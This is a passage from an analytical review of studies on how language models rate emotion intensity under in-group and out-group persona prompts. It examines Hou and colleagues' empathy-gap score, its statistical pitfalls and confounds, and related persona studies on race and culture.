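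Seshadri and colleagues found much greater instability in a test where a model fills in a missing word. The model associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men when the template used "is", 67% when it used "was", and 6% when it used "can be described as". *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) reports a similar problem in BERT, where indirect templates detected gender bias that direct ones missed.

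One way to defend the method is to claim less for it. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the Equity Evaluation Corpus as "a bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror". On this view, a gap is a warning to investigate, but its size does not estimate what happens in ordinary text. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had likewise presented the corpus as one of several ways to examine a system. This defence is reasonable, but it rules out ranking models to choose the least biased, the use that Seshadri and colleagues criticise most.

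Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, or wording may affect them differently. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two closed models, one of them GPT-6 Luna, on ratings of places, such as how intelligent the residents are. A developer could train a model to look unbiased on the exact wording of a published test, so the study compared the original prompt with four variants. Neither model was less biased with the original prompt than with the variants. Rewording mainly changed how often GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. In one condition, reversing the scale raised its refusals to rate intelligence from 10% to 61%.

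GPT-6 Luna also had a bias score near zero, but only because it rated almost every place close to 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 9.9. This resembles a ceiling effect, except that the ratings cluster in the middle of the scale instead of at the top.

### The corpus on prompted models

The Equity Evaluation Corpus has also been used to test models that follow instructions. In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) gave its sentences to four small models and asked them to rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100. The table shows the mean rating for sentences with African American names minus the mean for sentences with European American names.

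| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion parameters) | −4.3 | +1.3 | −1.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| LLaMA 8B | +1.8 | +0.1 | −3.5 |

Most gaps are below two points, and their direction varies between models. The largest is TinyLLaMA's 4.3-point anger gap between African American and European American names, which shrinks to less than one point when sentences with "displeasing" are excluded. For those sentences, TinyLLaMA gave a mean of 44 with African American names and 80 with European American names. Kumar and colleagues conclude that every model is biased in some way, but they report no significance tests for these gaps and used a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. The figures are therefore weak evidence for any particular bias. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

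Names also have little influence on the ratings because the emotion word in each sentence already indicates the intensity. With African American names, Phi-3.5 rated "furious" 56 points higher than "annoyed" on average (91 versus 35), while changing the race of the names moved either rating by about two points or less. If a sentence described an event and named the emotion without indicating its strength, the model would have to infer more, so identity could affect the rating more.

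## The experiment that varies both the rater's identity and the identity of the person rated

The writers in crowd-enVENT named an emotion but usually didn't say how strong it was, so a model has to infer more from their texts than from the template sentences. Hou and colleagues used 6,050 events from the dataset, leaving out only the "no emotion" texts, and varied the identities of both the perceiver and the experiencer.

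The identity labels fall into three categories:

- Race or ethnicity has 18 labels in four groups: five for White people, four for Black people, three for Asian people and six for Hispanic people. Examples are "a Caucasian", "an African American" and "a Latina".
- Nationality has 21 labels, all of the form "a person from Egypt".
- Religion has five: a Christian, a Muslim, a Jew, a Buddhist and a Hindu.

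Each category also includes the label "a person", which names no group. Within each category, Hou and colleagues paired every label as perceiver with every label as experiencer. This gives 19 × 19 pairs for race, 22 × 22 for nationality and 6 × 6 for religion, or 881 in all. They did not pair labels across categories, so a Muslim perceiver, for example, was never paired with an Egyptian experiencer.

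They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-7B, all of which anyone can download. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learned in training. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero.

### The prompts

The default prompt begins by assigning the model an identity, for example "You are a Hindu." It then tells the model to rate the intensity of the emotion from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely) and to give only the number. Finally, it says that the text is by, for example, a Muslim describing a situation in which they felt sadness, quotes the text, and asks how much sadness the person felt.

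Six other settings each change one part of this prompt and keep the rest.

| Setting | Change from the default |
|---|---|
| Mild persona | Adds that responses should closely mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities |
| Strict identity | Tells the model to adopt the identity and answer in strict accordance with its nature |
| Strict role | Tells the model to take the role and calls it critical to stay true to its characteristics |
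| Short scale | Ratings run from 0 to 10 |
| Full sentence | The emotion becomes part of the story ("I felt sad when...") |
| Third person | A larger model, Llama-3-70B, rewrites the story ("The person felt sad when they...") |

With 881 pairs, 6,050 events and seven settings, each model had to produce about 37 million ratings.

### From ratings to the empathy gap score

For each pair of identities, Hou and colleagues average the predicted intensity over the events:

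M⁰(g_p, g_exp) = (1/n) Σ I(e, g_p, g_exp)

Here n is the number of events, and the sum runs over all of them. The averages form a matrix with one cell per pair. The paper's methods section puts perceivers in the columns, but the figure captions and the later discussion of the results put them in the rows. This report follows the captions. The choice doesn't affect the overall gap, since in-group pairs lie on the same diagonal either way, but it determines whether a dark row or column in a figure describes a group as perceivers or as experiencers.

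The next step standardises the matrix. If μ is the mean of all the cells and σ is their standard deviation, then

M = (M⁰ − μ) / σ

Each cell is now measured in standard deviations above or below the average cell. The empathy gap score, δ, is the mean of the in-group cells of M minus the mean of the out-group cells. Neither mean includes the cells for "a person", because someone with no stated group is neither in-group nor out-group.

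An invented example with two groups shows what standardising does.

| | Experiencer from A | Experiencer from B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiver from A | 80 | 74 |
| Perceiver from B | 72 | 78 |

The in-group cells average 79 and the out-group cells 73, so the intensity gap is 6 points. The four cells have a mean of 76 and deviate from it by 4, −2, −4 and 2, which gives a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives a δ of about 1.90.

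If every deviation were a tenth as large, the cells would be 76.4, 75.8, 75.6 and 76.2. The intensity gap would fall to 0.6 points, which few people would notice on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation would also fall to a tenth of its size, so δ would still be 1.90. δ measures how much of the variation between cells corresponds to the difference between in-group and out-group, but not how large that variation is.

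This also makes δ easy to misread as the d that psychologists report. The d of 0.33 in the studies of faces divides a gap by the spread of individual ratings. δ instead divides a gap by the spread of cell means, each an average over thousands of events. That spread can be tiny, so a δ of 2 does not mean a bias six times as large as the human one. Dividing the gap by the spread of individual ratings would give a comparable figure, but Hou and colleagues do not report that spread.

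### Results by model and category

δ is a gap divided by σ, so multiplying δ by σ gives the gap in points. The table shows these gaps for the default prompt.

| Model | Category | δ | Chance range for δ | σ in points | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Race | 1.73 | −0.23 to 0.22 | 15.37 | 27 |
| | Nationality | 2.40 | −0.21 to 0.33 | 12.25 | 29 |
| | Religion | 1.97 | −0.61 to 1.18 | 18.73 | 37 |
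| Qwen-2-7B | Race | 1.16 | −0.20 to 0.19 | 4.46 | 5.2 |
| | Nationality | 1.09 | −0.26 to 0.20 | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| | Religion | 1.26 | −0.63 to 0.89 | 2.44 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Race | 0.58 | −0.17 to 0.16 | 1.13 | 0.7 |
| | Nationality | 0.72 | −0.23 to 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| | Religion | 0.46 | −0.39 to 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Race | 0.66 | −0.16 to 0.17 | 1.14 | 0.8 |
| | Nationality | 0.33 | −0.11 to 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.3 |
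| | Religion | −0.19 | −0.36 to 0.31 | 1.06 | −0.2 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that models predict higher intensity for in-group pairs in all three categories, and most values of δ support this. The four models, three categories and seven settings give 84 values, of which 72 are positive and above the range expected by chance. Race is the most consistent category, with all 28 of its values above that range.

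The intensity gap, measured in points, varies widely across the four models. For nationality, δ is about three times as large in Llama-3.1-8B as in Mistral-7B, but the intensity gap is more than fifty times as large. A gap of 29 points could turn a description of deep sadness into one of mild sadness, while a gap of half a point would disappear if a model rounded its answers to the nearest five. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B show a detectable in-group pattern that is too small to matter in almost any use, at least on average and with this prompt.

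Llama-3.1-70B is also the exception to the pattern. None of its seven values for religion is above the chance range, and three are below it. The most negative, −1.20, comes from the strict-identity prompt and corresponds to a gap of about 2.6 points in favour of *other* religions. Perhaps the larger model's training led it to avoid prejudice in a persona and to overcorrect, but the experiment doesn't test this. The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B does show that two models from the same family and release can behave very differently.

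The prompt settings show again how δ can hide a change in the size of the gap. For race, rewriting the stories in the third person lowers Llama-3.1-8B's δ only from 1.73 to 1.62, but the standard deviation falls from 15.37 to 7.80, so the gap halves, from 27 points to 13. Hou and colleagues likewise see little change when the scale runs from 0 to 10, but Llama-3.1-8B's nationality gap on that scale is 2.0 points, equivalent to 20 on the 100-point scale, compared with 29 at the default.

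The strict prompts raise δ in every category for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but lower it for Llama-3.1-70B. So telling a model to take its persona seriously does not reliably widen the gap.

### A problem with the conversion

Multiplying by σ is exact only if δ and σ come from the same standardised matrix, and for Llama-3.1-8B they probably do not. With the strict-identity prompt, its published δ for nationality is 3.78, which equals the gap between the highest cell in the matrix (2.76) and the lowest (−1.02). Since δ is the difference between the in-group and out-group averages, it could be that large only if all 21 in-group cells tied for the highest value and all 420 out-group cells tied for the lowest. The matrix would then average well below zero, but standardising makes the average exactly zero.

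Hou and colleagues probably left out the row and column for "a person" before they standardised the matrix for δ, but kept them when they computed σ and the extremes. Llama-3.1-8B gives higher ratings when an identity is unspecified, so those cells widen the spread. If so, the σ in the table is somewhat too large for that model, and so are the model's gaps. The 29 points for nationality would be an upper estimate, and the true figure might be several points lower. For the strict-identity prompt, multiplying δ by σ gives 74 points, but the published mean and extremes limit the gap to about 62.

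None of this undermines the contrast between the models, because a gap a few points smaller than 29 would still be far larger than the gaps for the other three.

δ is also hard to compare across categories, because the share of cells that are in-group differs. Only 21 of the 441 labelled nationality cells are in-group, compared with 86 of the 324 race cells. When fewer cells are in-group, a given gap between them and the rest adds less to the standard deviation, so δ can be larger. The in-group/out-group distinction accounts for a share p(1 − p)δ² of the variance between cells, where p is the in-group share of cells (assuming that the matrix excludes "a person"). For Llama-3.1-8B at the default, this is about 58% for race, 26% for nationality and 62% for religion. Nationality has the highest δ of the three but the lowest share of variance, and religion has the largest gap in points, so which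 category shows the most bias depends on the measure.

### Differences that are not in-group bias

Much of what the matrices contain lies outside δ. In the race matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, White perceivers give the highest ratings and Black perceivers the lowest, whoever the experiencer is. Asian experiencers receive the lowest ratings and Hispanic experiencers the highest, with "a Latina" at the top. Hou and colleagues wonder whether the last result reflects a stereotype about women and emotion, since "Latina" is one of only two labels in the set that mark gender. (The other is "Latino", which can also refer to people in general.)

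The differences are between whole rows, one for each rater identity, and whole columns, one for each experiencer identity. Predicted intensity is lower for Asian experiencers across rater identities, which is the same pattern as the shared belief about Black people's social pain.

For nationality and religion, such differences cancel out of δ. Each label appears once on the diagonal and equally often off it, so a perceiver who rates everyone low lowers the in-group and out-group averages by the same amount. For race, they don't necessarily cancel, because the groups have different numbers of labels. Hispanic experiencers make up 42% of the in-group cells and 30% of the out-group cells, while Asian experiencers make up 10% and 19%. If a model rated Hispanic experiencers 10 points higher than everyone else, regardless of perceiver, the race gap would grow by about 1.2 points without any in-group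 preference. That is small relative to the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, but for a model whose whole gap is under a point, even a difference of a few points between groups could matter.

Llama-3.1-8B rates emotions higher when either the perceiver or the experiencer is just "a person", so identity labels mostly lower its ratings, and out-group pairs lower them most. This looks more like a reduction for out-group pairs than an increase for in-group pairs, which is roughly what Cikara and colleagues found when they added people who belonged to neither team. The other three models show no consistent pattern for "a person", so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

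### Palestine and Israel, Ukraine and Russia

Some of the lowest cells pair people from countries in conflict. The lowest cell in Llama-3.1-8B's nationality matrix has "a person from Palestine" as the perceiver and "a person from Israel" as the experiencer. Hou and colleagues report a similar pattern for a Ukrainian perceiver and a Russian experiencer, and they suggest that the model reflects the history of these conflicts.

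The Palestinian–Israeli cell is 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, or about 11 points out of 100. This is an average over all 6,050 events, most of which have nothing to do with war. They include people feeling pride in a cake or relief after an exam, and the prompt already states that each person felt the emotion.

Ratings are low for the Palestinian perceiver in general, so the cell would be somewhat low even without a special effect for Israelis. To isolate that effect, one would subtract the row and column averages from the cell and add back the average of the whole matrix. The matrix average is 44. If the Palestinian row averaged 30 and the Israeli column 40 (both invented figures), the expected value of the cell would be 30 + 40 − 44 = 26, and an observed value of 11 would be 15 points lower than expected. Hou and colleagues report the raw cells without this correction.

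They also discuss these pairs in one direction only, with a Palestinian judging an Israeli and a Ukrainian judging a Russian. Results for the reverse pairings would help distinguish an effect of the conflict, which should appear in both directions, from a stereotype about how one side feels.

Explanations like these are easy to find after the fact. With 420 out-group pairs of nationalities, some of the lowest cells were likely to involve countries with a history of conflict. Hou and colleagues also link the Buddhist perceiver's small gaps to a culture of compassion, though the evidence is a single row from a single model. The conflict explanation is more convincing because the pair in the lowest cell is an obvious candidate for it, but a stronger test would list the hostile pairs in advance and check whether their cells were low.

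Hou and colleagues also compared all the ratings each nationality perceiver gave, using t-SNE, a method that places perceivers with similar ratings near each other on a flat map. The English-speaking and western European countries ended up close together, usually away from the Latin American, African and mostly Muslim ones. This is consistent with the model grouping countries by culture, but it could also arise if the model gave higher ratings under western personas, because t-SNE would then place those personas together for their similar overall ratings.

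Single cells can matter in the other models too. In Qwen-2-7B's nationality matrix, one of the 484 cells is about 65, while the average is 75. That cell is 7.21 standard deviations below the mean and accounts for a tenth of all the variance. A model with an average nationality gap of 1.5 points can therefore still score a particular pair 10 points below the mean.

### What the permutation test shows

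To check whether δ could be due to chance, Hou and colleagues shuffle the rows of the matrix and, independently, its columns, then recompute δ with the labels left in place. They repeat this 10,000 times. After a shuffle, the diagonal cells might hold a Hindu's ratings of Jews or a Muslim's ratings of Buddhists. If in-group pairs don't differ systematically from other pairs, the real δ should be typical of the shuffled values. Shuffling whole rows and columns, rather than individual cells, preserves each perceiver's general level of ratings.

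The paper's results table gives a range beside every δ and calls it a 95% confidence interval. A confidence interval normally surrounds an estimate and shows how uncertain it is, but these ranges roughly surround zero and contain the middle 95% of the shuffled values. The range of −0.21 to 0.33 for Llama-3.1-8B's nationality score means that chance pairings would rarely produce a δ near the observed 2.40. It doesn't show whether another set of events or labels would have produced 2.2 or 1.2. Randomly resampling the 6,050 events and recomputing δ each time would at least partly answer that.

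For religion, the test has very little power. δ depends only on which perceiver is matched with which experiencer on the diagonal, and five religions can be matched with five religions in 5! = 120 ways. Even if the correct matching gives the highest δ, the p-value cannot fall below 1/120, or about 0.008, regardless of the number of shuffles or events. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test, but above the threshold of 0.05/7, or about 0.007, required to correct for the seven prompt settings.

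With the default prompt, Mistral-7B's religion score is 0.46, which is inside its chance range, and the gap is under a point. The score falls outside that range with five of the other prompts.

Hou and colleagues also compare the ratings in each cell, event by event, with those for the perceiver's in-group pair and those for the experiencer's in-group pair. As in the tests on trained predictors, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant because there are thousands of events.

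The permutation test shows that the diagonal differs from other pairings of the same labels, but it doesn't explain why. Any other feature that distinguishes the diagonal cells would produce the same result, and one such feature is built into the prompts.

### The repeated label

When the perceiver and experiencer share a religion, the prompt names it twice. For example, it tells the model that it is a Hindu and then that a Hindu describes a situation. In an out-group prompt, the two labels differ. Even without any attachment to a group, a model might give higher numbers because a label is repeated, or because two different labels make the prompt look like a question about group differences.

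In the nationality and religion matrices, the rater and the person rated have exactly the same label in every in-group cell and in no out-group cell. Group membership and label repetition would therefore produce effects in the same cells, and reanalyzing those ratings cannot separate the two explanations.

Race offers a partial control because each group has several names. For example, a perceiver who is "a Caucasian" and an experiencer who is "a white person" form an in-group pair with different words for the group. The 86 in-group cells divide as follows if Latino, Latina and Latinx count as the same word.

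| Labels of perceiver and experiencer | In-group cells | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 18 | "a Black American" twice |
| Different, but with the same group word | 32 | "a Black person" and "a Black American" |
| No group word in common | 36 | "an African American" and "a Black person" |

These counts limit how much repetition alone can explain. If identical labels raised a rating and nothing else in the prompt had any effect, only 18 cells would have higher ratings. δ would average them with the other 68 in-group cells and could not exceed about 1.0. If a repeated group word had the same effect as a repeated label, 50 cells would have higher ratings, and the limit would be about 1.7.

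Llama-3.1-8B scores 1.73 at the default and 1.88 with the mild persona. The default score is barely over the limit for shared words, but that limit assumes nothing else in the matrix varies, and this matrix has clear differences between its rows and columns. Repeated words are therefore very unlikely to explain all of this model's race gap. Qwen-2-7B, at 1.16, is above the limit for identical labels but below the one for shared words. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B are below both limits, so by this arithmetic, repetition could explain all of their small race gaps.

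The paper's figures also suggest that the models treat "a Caucasian" and "a white person" as a match. Llama-3.1-8B's race matrix shows solid blocks of high ratings for each group. An effect limited to identical labels would produce only a thin diagonal line. For the other models, Hou and colleagues report that the cells that do not differ significantly from the in-group ratings are mostly in the same blocks.

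A model can recognise that two identities match in meaning without favouring its own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested models with meaningless group labels. They told 12 open models that they belonged to Group Blue and showed them a question to which seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. Without any group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.4% when the others also belonged to Group Blue and fell to 4.2% when they belonged to Group Green. Swapping the colours gave almost the same results.

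The experiment shows that a matching label can change a model's output even when the label has no history, stereotype or culture behind it, though adopting a wrong answer is a different task from rating someone's sadness. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reaches a related conclusion. It gives AI agents in cooperative games false labels for their model family, and attributes the group effect to the label visible in the prompt rather than to the agents' actual writing styles.

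If a match between arbitrary labels also raises predicted intensity, then part of the gap for Hindus or Egyptians doesn't come from anything the model learned about that particular religion or nation. That part might still count as in-group bias, since people also favour their own team when teams are assigned arbitrarily.

Several easy controls would help. The nationality and religion tests could use synonyms, pairing "an Egyptian" with "a person from Egypt". A "Group Blue" condition would measure the effect of matching labels that carry no meaning. The prompt could also test repetition alone by mentioning Hindus without giving the model a Hindu persona, for instance by saying that the collection also includes stories by Hindus. If ratings of a Hindu experiencer also rose then, the persona would not be the reason.

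### Refusals and ratings near zero

Refusals were rare in most of the experiment. Mistral-7B almost never refused, and Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate stayed below 0.6% in every setting. Qwen-2-7B at first returned strings of exclamation marks for some perceivers, among them "a white person" and "a person from Canada". Hou and colleagues attributed this to a technical fault and reran those prompts.

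The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on race. It lost 43% of the events to refusals with the strict-identity prompt and 54% with the strict-role prompt, compared with less than 2% with the default prompt. Hou and colleagues appear to have dropped an event from the entire matrix if any pair of identities drew a refusal, so these percentages are not the share of prompts the model refused. A few pairs drew most of the refusals. With the strict-role prompt, these pairs had a Latino, Latina or Latinx perceiver and a Black experiencer.

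Dropping the event everywhere is the better choice, because all the cells then average over the same events. If only the refused ratings were dropped, a Latino rater's average for Black experiencers would come from a milder or stranger set of events than the same rater's average for other Latinos. But the remaining 3,400 or 2,800 events may be unusual, since they are the ones the model didn't refuse to rate for any pair, and nobody knows whether the gap would have been larger or smaller on the others. The race scores of 2.18 and 2.09 with the strict prompts are therefore not directly comparable with the 1.73 at the default.

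The nationality results show that refusals are not why strict prompts raise δ in this model. The model lost under 3% of the events there, and δ rose even more, from 2.40 to about 3.8.

Refusal rates in newer models can also depend on whether the model is given a persona. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in an experiment with arbitrary groups. In one condition, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona and about 2% of the time with either an agreeable or a disagreeable one. A comparison between persona and no persona in that condition would set almost all of the answers against about three quarters of them.

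The answers that do contain a number may have a more serious problem. When told to adopt a nationality strictly, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average rating of 21 out of 100. The lowest cell in that matrix works out to about 0.9, so for at least one pair of nationalities the model must have answered 0 or close to it for nearly every event. The prompt states that the writer felt the emotion, so a rating of 0, or "not at all", is hardly an estimate of how strongly they felt it.

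Two other readings seem more plausible. The instructions allow only a number, so the model may give a zero in place of a refusal, which would be an artefact of the prompt. Alternatively, the zero may represent the persona's own indifference to the story, which would be close to an empathy bias in Cikara and colleagues' sense. The average of 11 in the Palestinian–Israeli cell is similarly ambiguous, because it could come from thousands of ratings around 11 or from a large majority of zeros and a minority of ordinary ratings around 70. The averages in the paper cannot distinguish these cases, but the distribution of the individual ratings could.

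The average cell in the default matrices of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B is between 76 and 80. The people who lived through the events rated them about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 80% of the way up. Llama-3.1-8B's averages are far lower, at 42 to 49. It therefore has both by far the largest gap and the ratings that look least like estimates of what the writers felt.

### Newer models

All four models date from 2024. Hou and colleagues suggest further tests on ChatGPT, Claude and the reasoning model o1, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the full design, with both identities varied, on later models. Studies that cite or resemble the experiment change an essential part of it.

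In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) tested four other models, including GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3. They varied the age, gender and culture of the user who describes the event but gave the model no identity, so their data contain no in-group or out-group pairs. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied only the model's persona and scored the supportive messages it wrote, for example on whether a message acknowledged the other person's feelings. Personas changed the scores of one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, a good deal. This fits the model's sensitivity to personas here, although scores for supportive messages don't measure how intense the model predicts an emotion to be.

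Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, come closest to showing that in-group preference persists in larger commercial systems. They found that several models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok-3.0, used more positive language about in-groups and more negative language about out-groups. These results concern tone, though, and a model can describe a group positively without rating its members' sadness any higher.

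Current models may show smaller gaps, since many of them reason before they answer. Hou and colleagues told the models to give only a number. Soffer and colleagues ran their experiment with and without reasoning, and reasoning removed most of the group effect. In the Group Blue test, the difference between following one's own group and following the other group shrank from about 12 percentage points to 3. It is unknown whether reasoning would have the same effect on intensity ratings. It could also widen the gaps, by letting the model work out what a strict portrayal of a Palestinian or a Ukrainian requires.

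Finding out would take far fewer than 37 million ratings. Testing all 36 pairs of religion labels on 300 events with the default prompt would require 10,800 short answers. Adding synonyms and a meaningless group as controls would roughly triple that number, but would be more informative than running another full matrix without them.

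## Ratings made under a single identity

Unlike Hou and colleagues, most researchers vary only one identity, either the persona's or the user's, which is cheap enough to do with recent commercial models. A difference in ratings between a Black and a White persona can show a stereotype about how Black people feel, but it can't show whether a model favours the group it has been assigned.

These experiments also do not measure emotion intensity in the strict sense, because the model is never asked to give a number for a named emotion. Some record the tone of a reaction, and others record which emotion the model picks. One uses a word list to convert the chosen emotion into an intensity.

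### Black, White and Asian personas reading headlines

AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) report the most detailed results on race in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small, inexpensive models from four companies. The models had to play 12 personas, such as a 25-year-old Black man, that combine three races (White, Black and Asian), two genders and two ages (25 and 60).

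Each persona reacted to 600 headlines that Snopes and PolitiFact had fact-checked, half false and half true. The model chose one word on each of six scales. These run from unhappy to happy, angry to calm, fearful to fearless, confused to confident, being controlled to being protected, and mentally exhausted to mentally sharp, with "neutral" in the middle.

The scales measure tone, so a mildly irritated persona and a furious one would both be "angry". AlDahoul and colleagues also calculate an "emotional activation rate", which is the share of answers that aren't neutral. They describe it as how strongly the model reacts, but a model that always answered "angry" would score 100% even if every answer reflected only slight annoyance.

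A model may choose an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers ran every prompt six times, once for each possible order of the three words, and kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. They also presented each headline with and without a label stating that it was true or false. Four models, six scales and four conditions give 96 comparisons between Black and White personas, of which 92 had enough variation to interpret.

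The difference was statistically significant in 84 of those 92 comparisons, and the Black personas got the more negative rating in 82 of the 84. The two exceptions are Claude's ratings of mood and control for false headlines labelled as false. The 84 results aren't independent, because the comparisons share the same headlines and only four models. Still, chance alone would produce only about five significant results among 92, and there would be no reason for them to point the same way.

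### How large the gaps are

AlDahoul and colleagues report most gaps as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For false headlines without a label, the median odds ratio for Black personas was 0.64, so their odds of a more positive answer were 64% of those for White personas. If White personas gave a neutral or positive answer half the time, Black personas would do so 39% of the time.

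Odds ratios can look dramatic when nearly all the answers are the same. For GPT-5.4 mini's mood ratings of false headlines labelled as false, the odds ratio was 0.014, about a seventyfold difference in the odds. But if negative counts as 0, neutral as 1 and positive as 2, the mean ratings differed by only 0.26. The table therefore shows the mean rating for Black personas minus the mean for White personas, averaged over the six scales.

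| Model | False headlines, no label | False headlines, labelled false | True headlines, no label | True headlines, labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.19 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.11 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

If 19 of every 100 answers moved one step down the scale, the gap would be −0.19. This shift is modest but large enough to notice in a system that answers thousands of people.

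Telling the models that a headline was false widened the gap for GPT-5.4 mini and Nemotron. The widest single gaps, both 0.59, were GPT-5.4 mini's for confidence and Nemotron's for control. Nemotron's figures in this condition were less certain because about half of its answers failed the agreement check. Claude's gap was almost zero, but this is weak evidence of fairness because most of its answers were positive once it was told the headline was false, which left little room for differences between personas.

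The stereotype of the angry Black person accounts for only part of the pattern. When false headlines were unlabelled, the widest gap in all four models was in mental state, with Black personas more often "mentally exhausted".

Asian personas were also mostly rated more negatively than White ones, but the gaps were smaller and less consistent than for Black personas. Of the 67 significant differences, 60 were negative. The median odds ratio for unlabelled false headlines was about 0.82, compared with 0.64 for Black personas. Five of the seven exceptions came from Llama, which portrayed Asian personas as happier or calmer than White ones, and the other two were again Claude's mood and control ratings. The gaps for Asian personas were clearest in fear, confidence and mental state. GPT-5.4 mini described Asian personas as "confused" even more often than Black ones when the headlines had no label.

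### Headlines that have nothing to do with race

A model might predict more negative reactions for Black personas because it associates Black people with negative feelings in general. It might also infer that a Black reader would be more troubled by news about racism or police violence, an inference many people would consider sensible.

To separate these explanations, two of the researchers identified 42 headlines that concerned race, immigration or policing, without seeing which headlines were true. On the other 558, Black personas still got significantly more negative ratings in 80 of the 92 comparisons. The median odds ratio was 0.59 on these 558 headlines and 0.61 on the 42, so the gap was about the same size in both groups.

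This is good evidence that concern about racial topics does not explain most of the gap, but weaker evidence that topic makes no difference, because 42 headlines are too few to detect a modest effect. The sorting also leaves in claims about elections or health care, which can matter more to some groups than others even when they don't mention race.

AlDahoul and colleagues propose equal ratings as a target for deployed systems and do not claim that real groups react alike. Their design can't show whether the word "Black" lowers the ratings or the word "White" raises them, since every persona has a race. They also ran the models without a persona, but those prompts told the model to imagine it was capable of emotions, so they differ from the persona prompts in more than identity.

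### Intensity looked up in a word list

In Malik and colleagues' experiment, a user profile can specify one of eight cultures, one of four genders and one of six age groups. Any of the three can be left out, which gives 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 profiles, including an empty one. In the first message the user introduces themselves, for example with "I am a 0-17 age category, Protestant Europe culture and male gender". The user then describes one of 300 events from the ISEAR dataset, and the model names the emotion in a single word.

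The intensity comes from the NRC Emotion Intensity Lexicon, a list of about 10,000 English words that scores each word from 0 to 1 on eight basic emotions. These are the scores for two of the words:

| Word | Anger | Disgust | Sadness | Each of the other five emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| ashamed | 0 | 0.438 | 0.719 | 0 |

Malik and colleagues compare the scores of the word a model chose for a profile with the scores of the word it chose when the profile's attribute was left out. The shift in intensity is the average difference over all events.

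This differs from asking for a number in two ways. First, the score depends only on the word, not on the event. If a model answers "angry" both for a broken bicycle and for a betrayal by a close friend, both events score 0.824, whereas a model rating anger from 0 to 100 could give 30 and 90. Second, a change in which emotion the model names shows up as a change in intensity. Suppose that adding a culture makes a model switch from "angry" to "ashamed" for 5 events in 100 and has no other effect. Mean anger then falls by 0.05 × 0.824 = 0.041 and mean sadness rises by 0.036, although the model never rated anyone's anger as weaker.

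Naming an emotion is a more natural task than choosing a number, and the answers don't depend on how a model uses a rating scale. But the method's results are best read as changes in which emotion the model chooses.

The clearest result is for users from "Confucian" cultures. The table shows the shifts when the profile includes only culture and when it also includes age and gender.

| Model | Anger, culture only | Anger, combined profiles | Sadness, culture only | Sadness, combined profiles |
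|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | −0.035 | −0.041 | +0.027 | +0.027 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.036 | −0.012 | +0.011 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.047 | −0.022 | +0.046 | +0.039 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.006 | −0.034 | +0.013 | +0.030 |

All four models attributed less anger and more sadness to these users. The paper's text puts the emotion intensity for Confucian culture "around 0.40 below the base state", but no shift in its table is nearly that large, so the figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. The description is also misleading because the models mostly replaced anger with sadness.

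Malik and colleagues derive the same anger score for Confucian and Catholic European countries from the Gallup World Poll, so real differences in anger don't obviously justify the shift.

### Combining attributes

Malik and colleagues conclude that combining attributes can weaken or reverse the effect of each. For LLaMA-3-70B, describing the user only as female raised anger by 0.007, while in combined profiles it lowered anger by 0.006. For male users, the shift went from −0.005 when gender was given alone to +0.003 in combined profiles. These reversals are tiny, since a shift of 0.007 corresponds to fewer than one event in 100 changing from "angry" to a word with no anger score.

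When the profile had other attributes, the fall in anger for Confucian users shrank in GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3 but grew in the other two models, so the weakening isn't general either. Some of the shrinkage may also come from averaging. The shift for a single attribute comes from 300 events with one profile, while the combined figure for a culture averages over dozens of profiles. An average over more answers varies less by chance, so extreme values become rarer even if the attributes don't influence each other.

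Several other figures in the paper are inconsistent, and the detailed tables are the safer source. The text says that anger is about 0.020 higher for male users than in the base state, but the detailed table shows this only for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The summary table gives a shift of −0.667 in how far replies explore the feelings of users over 55, but the detailed table gives −0.206. The summary table also appears to swap the gender and culture rows in the results on replies.

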